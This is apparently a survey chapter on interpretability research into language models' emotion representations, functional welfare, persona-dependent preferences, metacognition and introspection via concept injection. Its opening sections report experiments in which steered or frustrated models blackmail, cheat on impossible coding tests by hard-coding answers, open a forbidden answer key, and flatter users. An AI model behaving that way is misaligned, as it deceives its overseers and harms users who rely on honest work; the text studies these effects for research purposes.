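| "calm" added | 0% |
| "calm" subtracted | 66% |

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so neither a pleasant nor an unpleasant emotion is enough to cause it. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but with a larger amount, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations. Vectors of similar size had very different effects, which is hard to explain if steering merely disrupts the model.

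Without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active in versions of the prompt that led to more blackmail. This is weaker evidence, since there were only six versions.

The steered model also wrote frantic reasoning before it acted. Some of the effect may have come from those words, as with the J-space ablation in a similar scenario.

### Effects on cheating and flattery

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested how steering with the emotion vectors affects reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a test while defeating its purpose. They gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. As the steering strength of the "desperate" vector rose from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing "calm" over the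 same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. The 5% is the rate with "desperate" strongly subtracted, so it is not a baseline for the unsteered model.

One task was to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The model could cheat by checking whether the first few numbers were evenly spaced and, if they were, using a formula for the total. The formula gives a wrong answer if a later number breaks the pattern. Without steering, the model cheated 30% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector or subtracting the "calm" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100%, while subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero.

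When the "calm" vector was subtracted, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When the "desperate" vector was added, it cheated as often, but in the example given, its reasoning was composed and showed no emotion. The "desperate" vector can therefore affect what the model does without making its language desperate.

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors increased sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, while subtracting them reduced it but made the model harsher. In one prompt, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With "loving" added, it praised the user's extraordinary intuition and called the paintings a gift. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

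### Frustration without steering

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, looked for similar effects without steering. They repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, then gave the model a chance to break a rule, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all the difference came from the answer key, which the model opened 38 percentage points more often after rejections.

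Probes for frustration and desperation partly predicted the misbehaviour. A rise of one standard deviation in either reading was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of misbehaviour, after controlling for the number of rejections. But steering with the desperation direction reduced misbehaviour from 45% to 41% rather than increasing it, and a random direction of the same size had about the same effect.

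Jhaveri and colleagues consider this weak evidence against a causal role because their steering was gentle. Gemma is also a different model from Sonnet 4.5, and other researchers have found little sign that hidden valence affects its choices. The result still leaves open whether the desperation direction contributes to rule-breaking in Gemma or merely accompanies it. In their survey of earlier studies, Jhaveri and colleagues also found that states that arose without steering were weaker than those induced by it. The large effects in Sonnet 4.5 may therefore overstate how much such states matter in ordinary use.

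### Whose emotion, and for how long

The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text. They tend to reflect the user's emotion while the model reads the user's message, and the tone of the reply once the model's turn begins. When Sofroniew and colleagues chose prompts in which the user's emotion and the reply's tone should differ, readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply ($r = 0.11$). The readings at the colon predicted the emotional content of the reply better ($r = 0.87$) than those at the end of the user's message ($r = 0.59$).

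Context carries over to some extent. In one pair of prompts, a user says that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party. In late layers, the "happy" vector stayed more active in the "really good" version while the model read the identical words about the party. The difference was small during those words and grew large at the colon just before the model's reply.

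The researchers also searched for a lasting emotional state that would be readable at every token, whether or not it was relevant there. They generated dialogues in which a character has a stated emotion but hides it or talks about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the activations. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it hardly responded to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content.

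The classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, the kind of error that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are meant to expose. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear classifier misses, or only implicitly, in stored keys and values that attention heads read when the emotion becomes relevant.

The researchers also found no emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant, the character that the model plays in conversation. When they varied two speakers' emotions independently, the model used one set of vectors for whoever was speaking and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other party. The sets stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". A person's own fear has a special status compared with a friend's, but the model uses the same vectors for the Assistant as for any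 other speaker.

Assistant training changes how active the vectors are. When the same vectors are applied to both models, "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" are more active just before a reply in the post-trained model than in the base model, and "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" are less active. The shift was nearly the same for neutral and emotionally charged prompts ($r = 0.90$). When a user asked how the model felt about Anthropic possibly withdrawing it, "brooding" was much stronger after post-training and "cheerful" much weaker. The training seems to have given the Assistant a more subdued temperament, using representations that the base model already had.

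### The objection from the psychology of emotion

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that emotions have two core functions, interpreting a situation in light of a person's concerns and reorganising how that person deals with it. Fear, for instance, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions and prepares the person to escape. These changes last long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour. On this view, these changes are part of the fear itself, so a system without them does not have fear in a functional sense.

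Goldenberg and Gross do not require a body or conscious feeling for emotion. They think a crowd can have a collective emotion, because a shared threat can narrow the whole group's attention and speed up its decisions. They accept that Claude evaluates situations flexibly, but they have two objections to calling the result emotion.

The first concerns consistency. The same event may frighten one person and excite another, and a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. A single, stable vector for fear therefore looks to them more like knowledge of the concept of fear than a state of fear.

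However, a stable vector can come from averaging different activation patterns. Suppose half of all frightening stories produce the activation $(4,0)$, the other half produce $(0,4)$, and neutral stories produce $(0,0)$. The difference between the averages is $(2,2)$. Both kinds of frightening story score 8 on this vector and neutral stories score 0, so the vector detects fear perfectly even though the two kinds activate different components. Sofroniew and colleagues report averages, which show little about how much individual cases vary. They could measure this variation using the stories they already have.

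The two sides disagree less here than the objection suggests, because Sofroniew and colleagues also describe the vectors as representations of emotion concepts. They use "functional emotion" only for the behaviour that those representations drive.

The second objection, about reorganisation, is harder to answer. Goldenberg and Gross argue that every forward pass has the same computational structure, and that Claude's emotion vectors affect its output only as any other feature of the context does. They state that attention does not narrow, nothing speeds up, and there is no lasting change in how the model weighs incoming information.

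The fixed structure rules out faster processing of a single token, but a vector added to the residual stream can still change where attention heads read from, and a model can deliberate for more or fewer tokens before it acts. Sofroniew and colleagues did not report measuring either, so their results cannot show that attention stays the same. They did observe some changes in the model's reasoning that went beyond the tone of its output. Strong anger disrupted its planning, and removing nervousness took away most of its scruples.

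But the researchers added those vectors at every step, so the persistence came from the experiment. Without steering, the emotion representations they found were mostly local. They acknowledge that this differs from people, who stay sad after bad news even while reading something cheerful. They reply that a transformer can look up earlier emotional content whenever it needs to, so persistence may be the wrong criterion.

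That reply works only if the model does look it up when the topic changes. Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment offers a small test of this. They asked Gemma an unrelated question about a refrigerator after repeated rejections. The frustration in its replies had been building from turn to turn, but it then dropped almost to zero, although the model still reported more negative feelings on a questionnaire. A person in the same position would probably still answer rather curtly.

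### A functional welfare axis

Goldenberg and Gross ask, in part, for a single state that changes several kinds of processing together. *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) describes the closest candidate so far, a direction found by training language models to navigate a maze. The models learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The maze was made of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations, with a reward for reaching one kind of tile and a penalty for reaching another.

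Han and colleagues built one concept vector from maze moves that led to rewards and another from moves that led to penalties. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, forming an axis. Although nothing in the maze was sad or frightening, the penalty vector aligned with vectors for negative emotions and promoted words about failure and impossibility. Steering the models with the penalty vector on tasks unrelated to the maze made them describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and repeatedly abandon lines of reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

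These results held across model families and sizes, and when the researchers swapped which tile earned the reward. The vectors also worked in models that had not been trained on the maze, and similar effects appeared in models trained only to predict text. Han and colleagues conclude that the training used an axis that already existed. They interpret this axis as a representation of functional welfare, meaning how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals, and make no claim about experience.

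This matches the second function of emotion better than anything in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments does, because one direction changes confidence, persistence and willingness to help at the same time. The match is still incomplete, since the effects come from steering and the study does not show that the axis keeps a model in one state over a long task.

Jhaveri and colleagues also object to the definition. A model that represents itself as failing might cheat, give up or become cautious, so low functional welfare does little to predict what it will do next. They would count a state as functional welfare only if it includes dispositions like those that indicate good or bad welfare in people or animals. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) starts from behaviour instead, and reports that models treat some experiences as bad and try to end them when they can. Its separate measures of wellbeing agree more closely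 in larger models. In Gemma, Jhaveri and colleagues found only partial agreement between indicators. Rejection moved every indicator towards distress, but the situation that scored worst varied by indicator, which suggests several related states instead of one.

### Preferences that depend on the persona

A person's emotions reflect their own concerns, but a language model can play many characters, or personas, with opposite concerns. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, investigated whether each persona has a separate internal code for its preferences. They asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B which of two tasks to complete, calculated a score for each task from thousands of these choices, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations. On tasks left out of its training, the probe's predictions correlated with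 the scores at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

A probe like this might only detect topics that models tend to like, so Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed the persona. They wrote 500 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks on the same topics and supplied a response that carried out each task. For Gemma's default Assistant, the probe scored the harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. A similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text also moved in that direction but still scored the harmful tasks lower, so the content of the conversation does not fully explain the reversal.

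Steering supported this interpretation. In Gemma, adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99 over the range of strengths tested. A random direction had no effect. The probe's direction came from the Assistant's choices, yet it also controlled the choices of six other personas. Adding it during open-ended conversation made the evil persona more evil.

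The results are less clear outside these conditions. The same method did not steer Qwen's choices. When the researchers gave Qwen a sadistic persona through further training instead of a prompt, a probe trained on the Assistant was useless for predicting the persona's preferences, and vice versa. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to fit different personas into a shared code, while a larger one can represent them separately.

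At least in Gemma, the same task can count as good or bad depending on whose concerns apply. This is close to the first function that Goldenberg and Gross describe, and it addresses part of their complaint about rigid signatures. It also agrees with Sofroniew and colleagues' finding about speakers, since in both cases the model reuses one representation for different characters. Such a representation, if it belongs to anyone, belongs to the character the model is currently playing.

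### Emotion without character

The philosophical objection in Zare (2026), *Functional Emotion Without Character*, starts from this lack of an owner. Zare accepts that language models have a limited but genuine emotional organisation, and that steering provides strong evidence for its causal role. What they lack, on this account, is character in Aristotle's sense: stable dispositions to feel and act in certain ways, which an individual forms through experience. Zare argues that character requires three things:

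- stakes of its own, meaning internal variables that affect whether the system can keep going and that it has to regulate;
- continuity over time, so that past episodes change how it responds to later ones;
- a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values.

Shame shows why these conditions might matter. It requires a self whose faults others can see, a past that belongs to that self and a future reputation to lose. A model can write convincingly about shame and activate the relevant concept without having any of these. Saved notes from earlier conversations do not supply them either, unless past events still change how the model evaluates things when the notes are not in its context. The evil persona illustrates Zare's point about values, since a few sentences in a prompt reversed what Gemma treated as good.

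One could object that this standard is too high, since a baby can be frightened before it has a life story or settled values. Zare's framework is compatible with this, because under it a system can have emotions if it has stakes but no lasting history. The crucial condition for the claim about functional emotions is therefore the first one, having stakes.

Zare also takes seriously a simpler explanation of the findings, which is that a model acquires the rich structure of emotion concepts in human writing by learning to predict that writing. Steering cannot rule this out, because amplifying a concept that helps to predict text will also change the text the model produces. To show that an emotion belongs to the system itself, researchers would need to find a representation that follows the system's own circumstances in a way that human writing does not fully explain.

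Zare proposes testing this with an agent that has a real, enforced limit, such as a quota of tool calls. Running out should reorganise the agent's planning in a way that reading about a limit does not. One of Sofroniew and colleagues' transcripts comes close to this situation. Late in a long programming session, Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient, and the "desperate" vector became more active. The limit may well have been real, but the vector rose on a sentence about it, and might have done the same for a story character who was running out of time.

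## Monitoring knowledge: how models register what they do not know

Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still be sure of recognising it on a list, and is often right. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. It is a form of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes. Other forms are confidence, a judgement of how likely an answer is to be right, and error detection, as when a typist notices a slip without looking at the screen. The "damn" that appears in Claude's J-space after the model tries and fails to suppress a concept may be a counterpart of error detection. Language models also sometimes decline to answer questions about people they have no information on, so something in them must distinguish those people from others.

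### Calibration, sensitivity and access

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 80% of the time when they are 80% confident. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of a participant who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one, and who is therefore perfectly sensitive but badly calibrated. Someone who gets 70% of the questions right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

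AUROC, a common measure of sensitivity, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for the first person and 0.5, no better than chance, for the second. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) points out that standard calibration scores depend both on how much a model knows and on how well its confidence tracks that knowledge. Psychologists have a measure that separates the two, but it requires a choice between two alternatives. An earlier version of the paper applied this measure to open-ended questions, where it is close to 1 by construction, and the current version drops those results.

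Neither calibration nor sensitivity shows where a model's confidence comes from. A quiz contestant might be sure about capital cities and doubtful about medieval popes only because most people find popes harder. A stranger who read the questions could then predict the contestant's results about as well as the contestant could. To show that a model's confidence draws on an internal signal, researchers need cases where the model's knowledge differs from what the question suggests.

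### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and worsened calibration, so the result depended on comparing concrete options. The researchers also had models answer open questions and then judge whether their answers were true. Without examples, the models typically put the probability that an answer was true near 50%. Their judgments were much better when they were given 20 examples, especially when they could compare an answer with others they had generated.

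In the test closest to a feeling of knowing, a model predicted how likely it was to answer a question correctly before answering it. Researchers generated 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with a small added output, to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, they reached 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on story completion, and they were often badly calibrated on these new tasks.

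Kadavath and colleagues realised that the model might have learned how hard questions are in general rather than what it knew itself. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own knowledge somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that the predictions contained some information about the particular model. But like a probe, the added output is evidence only that the model contains this information, not that the model uses it.

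### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that models do use. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they then calculated

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

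where $f$ is the share of names in each group that activated the feature at the name's last token. A feature that responded to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find a general feature, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, and they found a feature for unknown names in the same way.

The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Unknown-name features also tended to respond to the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

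The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown names to the post-trained Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of them, while removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though it could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent basketball player named Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The removal experiment is stronger evidence than the additions because the added vectors were about twice as long as a typical activation.

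The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, so assistant training seems to have linked refusals to an existing distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads in the upper layers, which extract the requested attribute from a name's vector, attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature to a known name reduced their attention to it. In psychological terms, the feature contributes to control as well as monitoring. It has less influence on the model's statements about its knowledge. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly.

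Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of coming errors in the post-trained version of the earlier Gemma 2B. The activation of one feature just before the model answered predicted, with an AUROC of 0.73, whether the answer would be wrong. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements that something is unknown, for example that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The model may therefore be applying a general concept of missing information to itself, much as it uses the same emotion vectors for itself and for other characters.

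### A refusal that recognition switches off

Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku show how such features can produce or prevent a refusal. Researchers at Anthropic asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name it does not recognise:

1. The conversation format activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
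3. The word "sport" activates features that push the model to name one.
4. The "can't answer" features outweigh this push, and the model apologises that it has no record of such a person.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". The model therefore declines by default and answers when recognition overrides that default.

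A toy version with invented numbers shows how the circuit can go wrong. Let $k$ be the strength of recognition, from 0 to 1. The "unfamiliar name" signal $u$ and the "can't answer" signal $c$ are

$$u = 1-k, \qquad c = \max(0,\; 1 + u - 2k),$$

and the model declines if $c$ is greater than 1, the strength of the push to answer. For Batkin, $k=0$, so $u=1$ and $c=2$, and the model declines. For Jordan, $k=1$, so both signals are 0 and the model answers.

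The researchers also asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who led the work on memory cells in recurrent networks. Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. In the toy version, $k=0.6$ gives $u=0.4$ and $c=0.2$, so the model answers. Recognising the name switches off the refusal but does not supply a paper's title, so the model produces a plausible one. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. In the toy version, lowering $k$ to 0.2 has the same effect by raising $c$ to 1.4.

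Other interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known" features for Batkin made Claude name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The graphs therefore probably capture only part of the mechanism.

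The error with Karpathy resembles a human one. In experiments, people who have recently seen the words of a question feel surer that they know the answer, even when they are no more likely to produce it. Their confidence depends partly on how familiar the question seems, and Claude's refusals similarly depend on how familiar the name seems. This is some evidence that the two are organised similarly. But an outsider can also judge familiarity, since anyone who follows sport could guess that a language model has information about Jordan and not about Batkin.

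### Predicting one's own behaviour

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which people know in themselves differently from how others know it. Barez and colleagues describe a corresponding hypothesis that a language model interpreting itself can reach internal information that studying its behaviour would not reliably reveal.

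Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by comparing how well two models predicted the same behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A typical question gave the opening of a sentence and asked for the second character of the word that Llama would write next. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples about Llama. Both models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. If Llama relied only on its training examples, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did.

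| Model predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

These results are for sets of tasks not included in training. Giving GPT-4o more examples did not close the gap, since its accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35%.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Although the model received no new examples of self-prediction, its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. It must have been drawing on more than memorised facts about how it used to behave.

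Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model could internally work out that it would continue with "Fuji", then take the second letter, "u". This is the same kind of two-step reasoning as going from "spins webs" to "spider" to "8". Self-simulation would give the model an advantage over other models, but it would not require any structure that monitors the model's states. People can similarly find out whether they can solve a puzzle by solving it.

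Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. Models could not beat a simple baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the main character's name in a story, perhaps because such outputs are too long to simulate in one forward pass. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would give in to pressure to change an answer. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

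### Negative results on privileged access

A model might predict itself better than another model does simply because the two models are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing 21 open models, some of them nearly identical. A few differed only in the random weights they started from. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, the researchers measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave them:

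$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If models can introspect, model A's answers should match A's own probabilities better than those of a near-copy.

The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. It was higher for pairs of similar models, but a model was no better at predicting itself than this similarity would predict. The probability of a whole sentence is a sum over its tokens, which a model never needs to calculate. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking only which of two words was the better continuation, and the result was the same. These models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did poorly before they were trained in it. The two studies are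 therefore compatible if privileged access has to be trained.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, examined an apparent case of introspection from earlier research. A model had been asked to write a sentence and then say whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. Song and colleagues varied the instructions as well as the temperature. All four models they tested, from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models' judgements were no better than chance or the judgements of other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence.

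Song and colleagues compare this to someone who learns they have a fever by reading a thermometer. They propose that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less computation. This condition, applied strictly, might also exclude the self-prediction results, because anyone with access to the model could run it on the prompt and see what it writes. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Song and colleagues still cite the self-prediction results as evidence of privileged access, so it is unclear how strictly they mean the condition.

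Later work remains divided. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that models do have privileged access to their own arbitrary preferences, which they could not guess from general knowledge about language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence as mixed.

### Stated confidence in newer models

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. If each is reporting on its own knowledge, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to get the question right. They measured this for every pair of models using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, which averaged 0.037 on factual questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics.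 This small effect disappeared when they compared models with similar overall accuracy.

The exception was another set of mathematics problems, where the average was 0.072. The effect there came mainly from comparing models trained to reason at length with models that weren't. Many of the reasoning models simulated themselves in writing by solving the problem before saying whether they could.

The models mostly agreed about which questions were hard, but their shared judgement was not very accurate. On factual questions, its correlation with actual difficulty was 0.59, which fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting left out questions on which nearly all the models agreed or performed alike. They also asked one or two models per benchmark about each question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as a measure of confidence. On factual questions, the average judgement of all the models predicted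 Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy better (AUROC 0.750) than Haiku's own confidence did (0.622).

Some of the information missing from the model's stated confidence was in its reasoning. On legal questions, a Gemini model's confidence was no better than chance (AUROC 0.474), while a simple classifier reached 0.788 using surface features of the question and of what the model wrote while judging its ability, such as how often it hedged. The test required a yes-or-no answer, so it may underestimate what models could report on a finer scale. It also measures only what models say, so an internal feature like Ferrando's could distinguish known from unknown names even if the stated confidence did not reflect it.

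A single model's confidence can also track its accuracy much better on one task than on another. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash reported a confidence of 10 out of 100 in its estimate of the number of New York subway stations, and across that task the correlation between its confidence and accuracy was 0.55. On another task, it reported a confidence of 100 for eleven of twelve facts and 95 for the twelfth, whether or not its answers were right.

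### Information that is not in the text

General knowledge about hard questions cannot help a model if the text is the same on every trial. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied this principle in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* to test three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They showed each model ten labelled tokens and, on some trials, used concept injection to alter its activations at one of them. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none".

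| Model | Altered position named correctly | "None" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and performance varied widely between them. With digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of the unaltered trials. The researchers also kept only the concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials, so the figures for altered positions are higher than they would be for concepts in general.

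Activation patching distinguished a set of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers, which affected whether the model reported a position at all, from one or two "router" heads in a later layer, which helped determine the position it reported. Zou and colleagues replaced the gate heads' outputs with those produced when one position is altered, and the router heads' outputs with those produced when a different position is altered. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%. Restoring the gate heads' unaltered outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the position. As with Claude's refusals, one part of the network influences whether the model gives a specific answer, and another helps supply it.

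The models did better on this task than an observer who saw only the text, who could do no better than chance. They had no clear advantage over an observer who could see the activations. From a certain layer onwards, Zou and colleagues could also recover the altered position with a simple method that sorts activations into groups.

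## Monitoring internal states: whether models detect an injected concept

Language models are trained on text full of people describing their thoughts, so they can fluently describe their own whether or not the description matches anything inside them. Even an accurate description may not come from introspection. For example, a model can correctly call itself a transformer because it learned this in training, without examining its own layers. Researchers therefore can't tell from conversation alone whether a model is introspecting. To check its report about an internal state, they need to know what the state is, and the most reliable way to know is to create the state themselves.

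Concept injection steers a model with a concept vector. Zou and colleagues asked their models only to say which of ten tokens, if any, the researchers had altered. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked nine Claude models more openly whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

### How the experiment works

Lindsey made a vector $v$ for "bread" by recording the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. As in other steering experiments, Lindsey replaced the activation $h$ at a chosen layer with $h + \alpha v$. Before asking the question, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the answer.

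A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought, and then named the right concept. The order matters because steering with "bread" makes a model likely to write "bread", and a model that has just done so for no reason could infer from its own words that something is wrong. The yes-or-no question requires more than naming the concept, because a push towards "bread" gives the model no obvious reason to say "yes". Without that question, a model could begin "I am thinking about", be pushed by the injection to finish with "bread", and so make a true statement without having registered anything beforehand.

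Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. This figure is probably slightly too high because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, each tested on 50 trials. Anthropic's publicly released models produced no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. Random vectors had to be much longer than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

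Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking 20 questions whose answer is no, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model did not say "yes" more often. Another version of the prompt told the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, in case it was claiming detections only so that it could mention the injected concept, such as bread. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of trials. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

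The injection might also have made the model hallucinate the word in its input. To check, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word came to mind. All nine models did well above chance on both requests, so the injected concept had not replaced the text. Different attention heads may retrieve the two kinds of information, which would require no special capacity for self-observation.

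### A default answer of "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 concepts to trace how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. In the later feed-forward layers, "gate" features make the answer "no" more likely unless suppressed. An injection activates a huge number of weaker features in the layers just after it. Each responds to changes in a particular direction, and some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Together, these weaker features suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". The mechanism resembles the circuit that makes Claude decline questions about unfamiliar names.

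When the researchers returned the gate features to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time when they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection.

An invented example shows how such a circuit could work. Suppose that the normal activation is $(1,1)$, that the early features together measure the total distance $m$ that the two numbers have moved from it, and that the gate is

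$$g = \max(0,\; 1.5 - m).$$

The model outputs "no" whenever $g$ is above zero. Adding $(2,0)$ gives $m=2$ and $g=0$, so the model outputs "yes". Adding $(0,2)$ or $(-2,0)$ has the same effect. Adding $(1,0)$ leaves $g$ at 0.5, so the model outputs "no" and fails to detect the injection.

Gemma seems to detect injected concepts along more than one direction. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, then the reverse of that difference. Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs. A mechanism that measured activity along a single direction would respond to at most one of them.

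The invented gate receives only a total, so its output doesn't indicate which concept caused the change. Gemma also seems to identify the concept by a largely separate process in later layers. When the researchers started Gemma's answer with a claim that it had detected a concept, it named the right one 57.7% of the time. Returning the gates to their normal values reduced this only to 46.2%.

### What post-training adds

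The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. To find out when the ability to detect injections develops, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published copies from successive stages of training. The model could not distinguish trials with an injection from those without one after training on example answers, but it could after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The subject matter of the pairs made little difference, but shuffling which answer counted as better removed the effect. None of this training was about injections, and it is unclear why it produced the ability to detect them.

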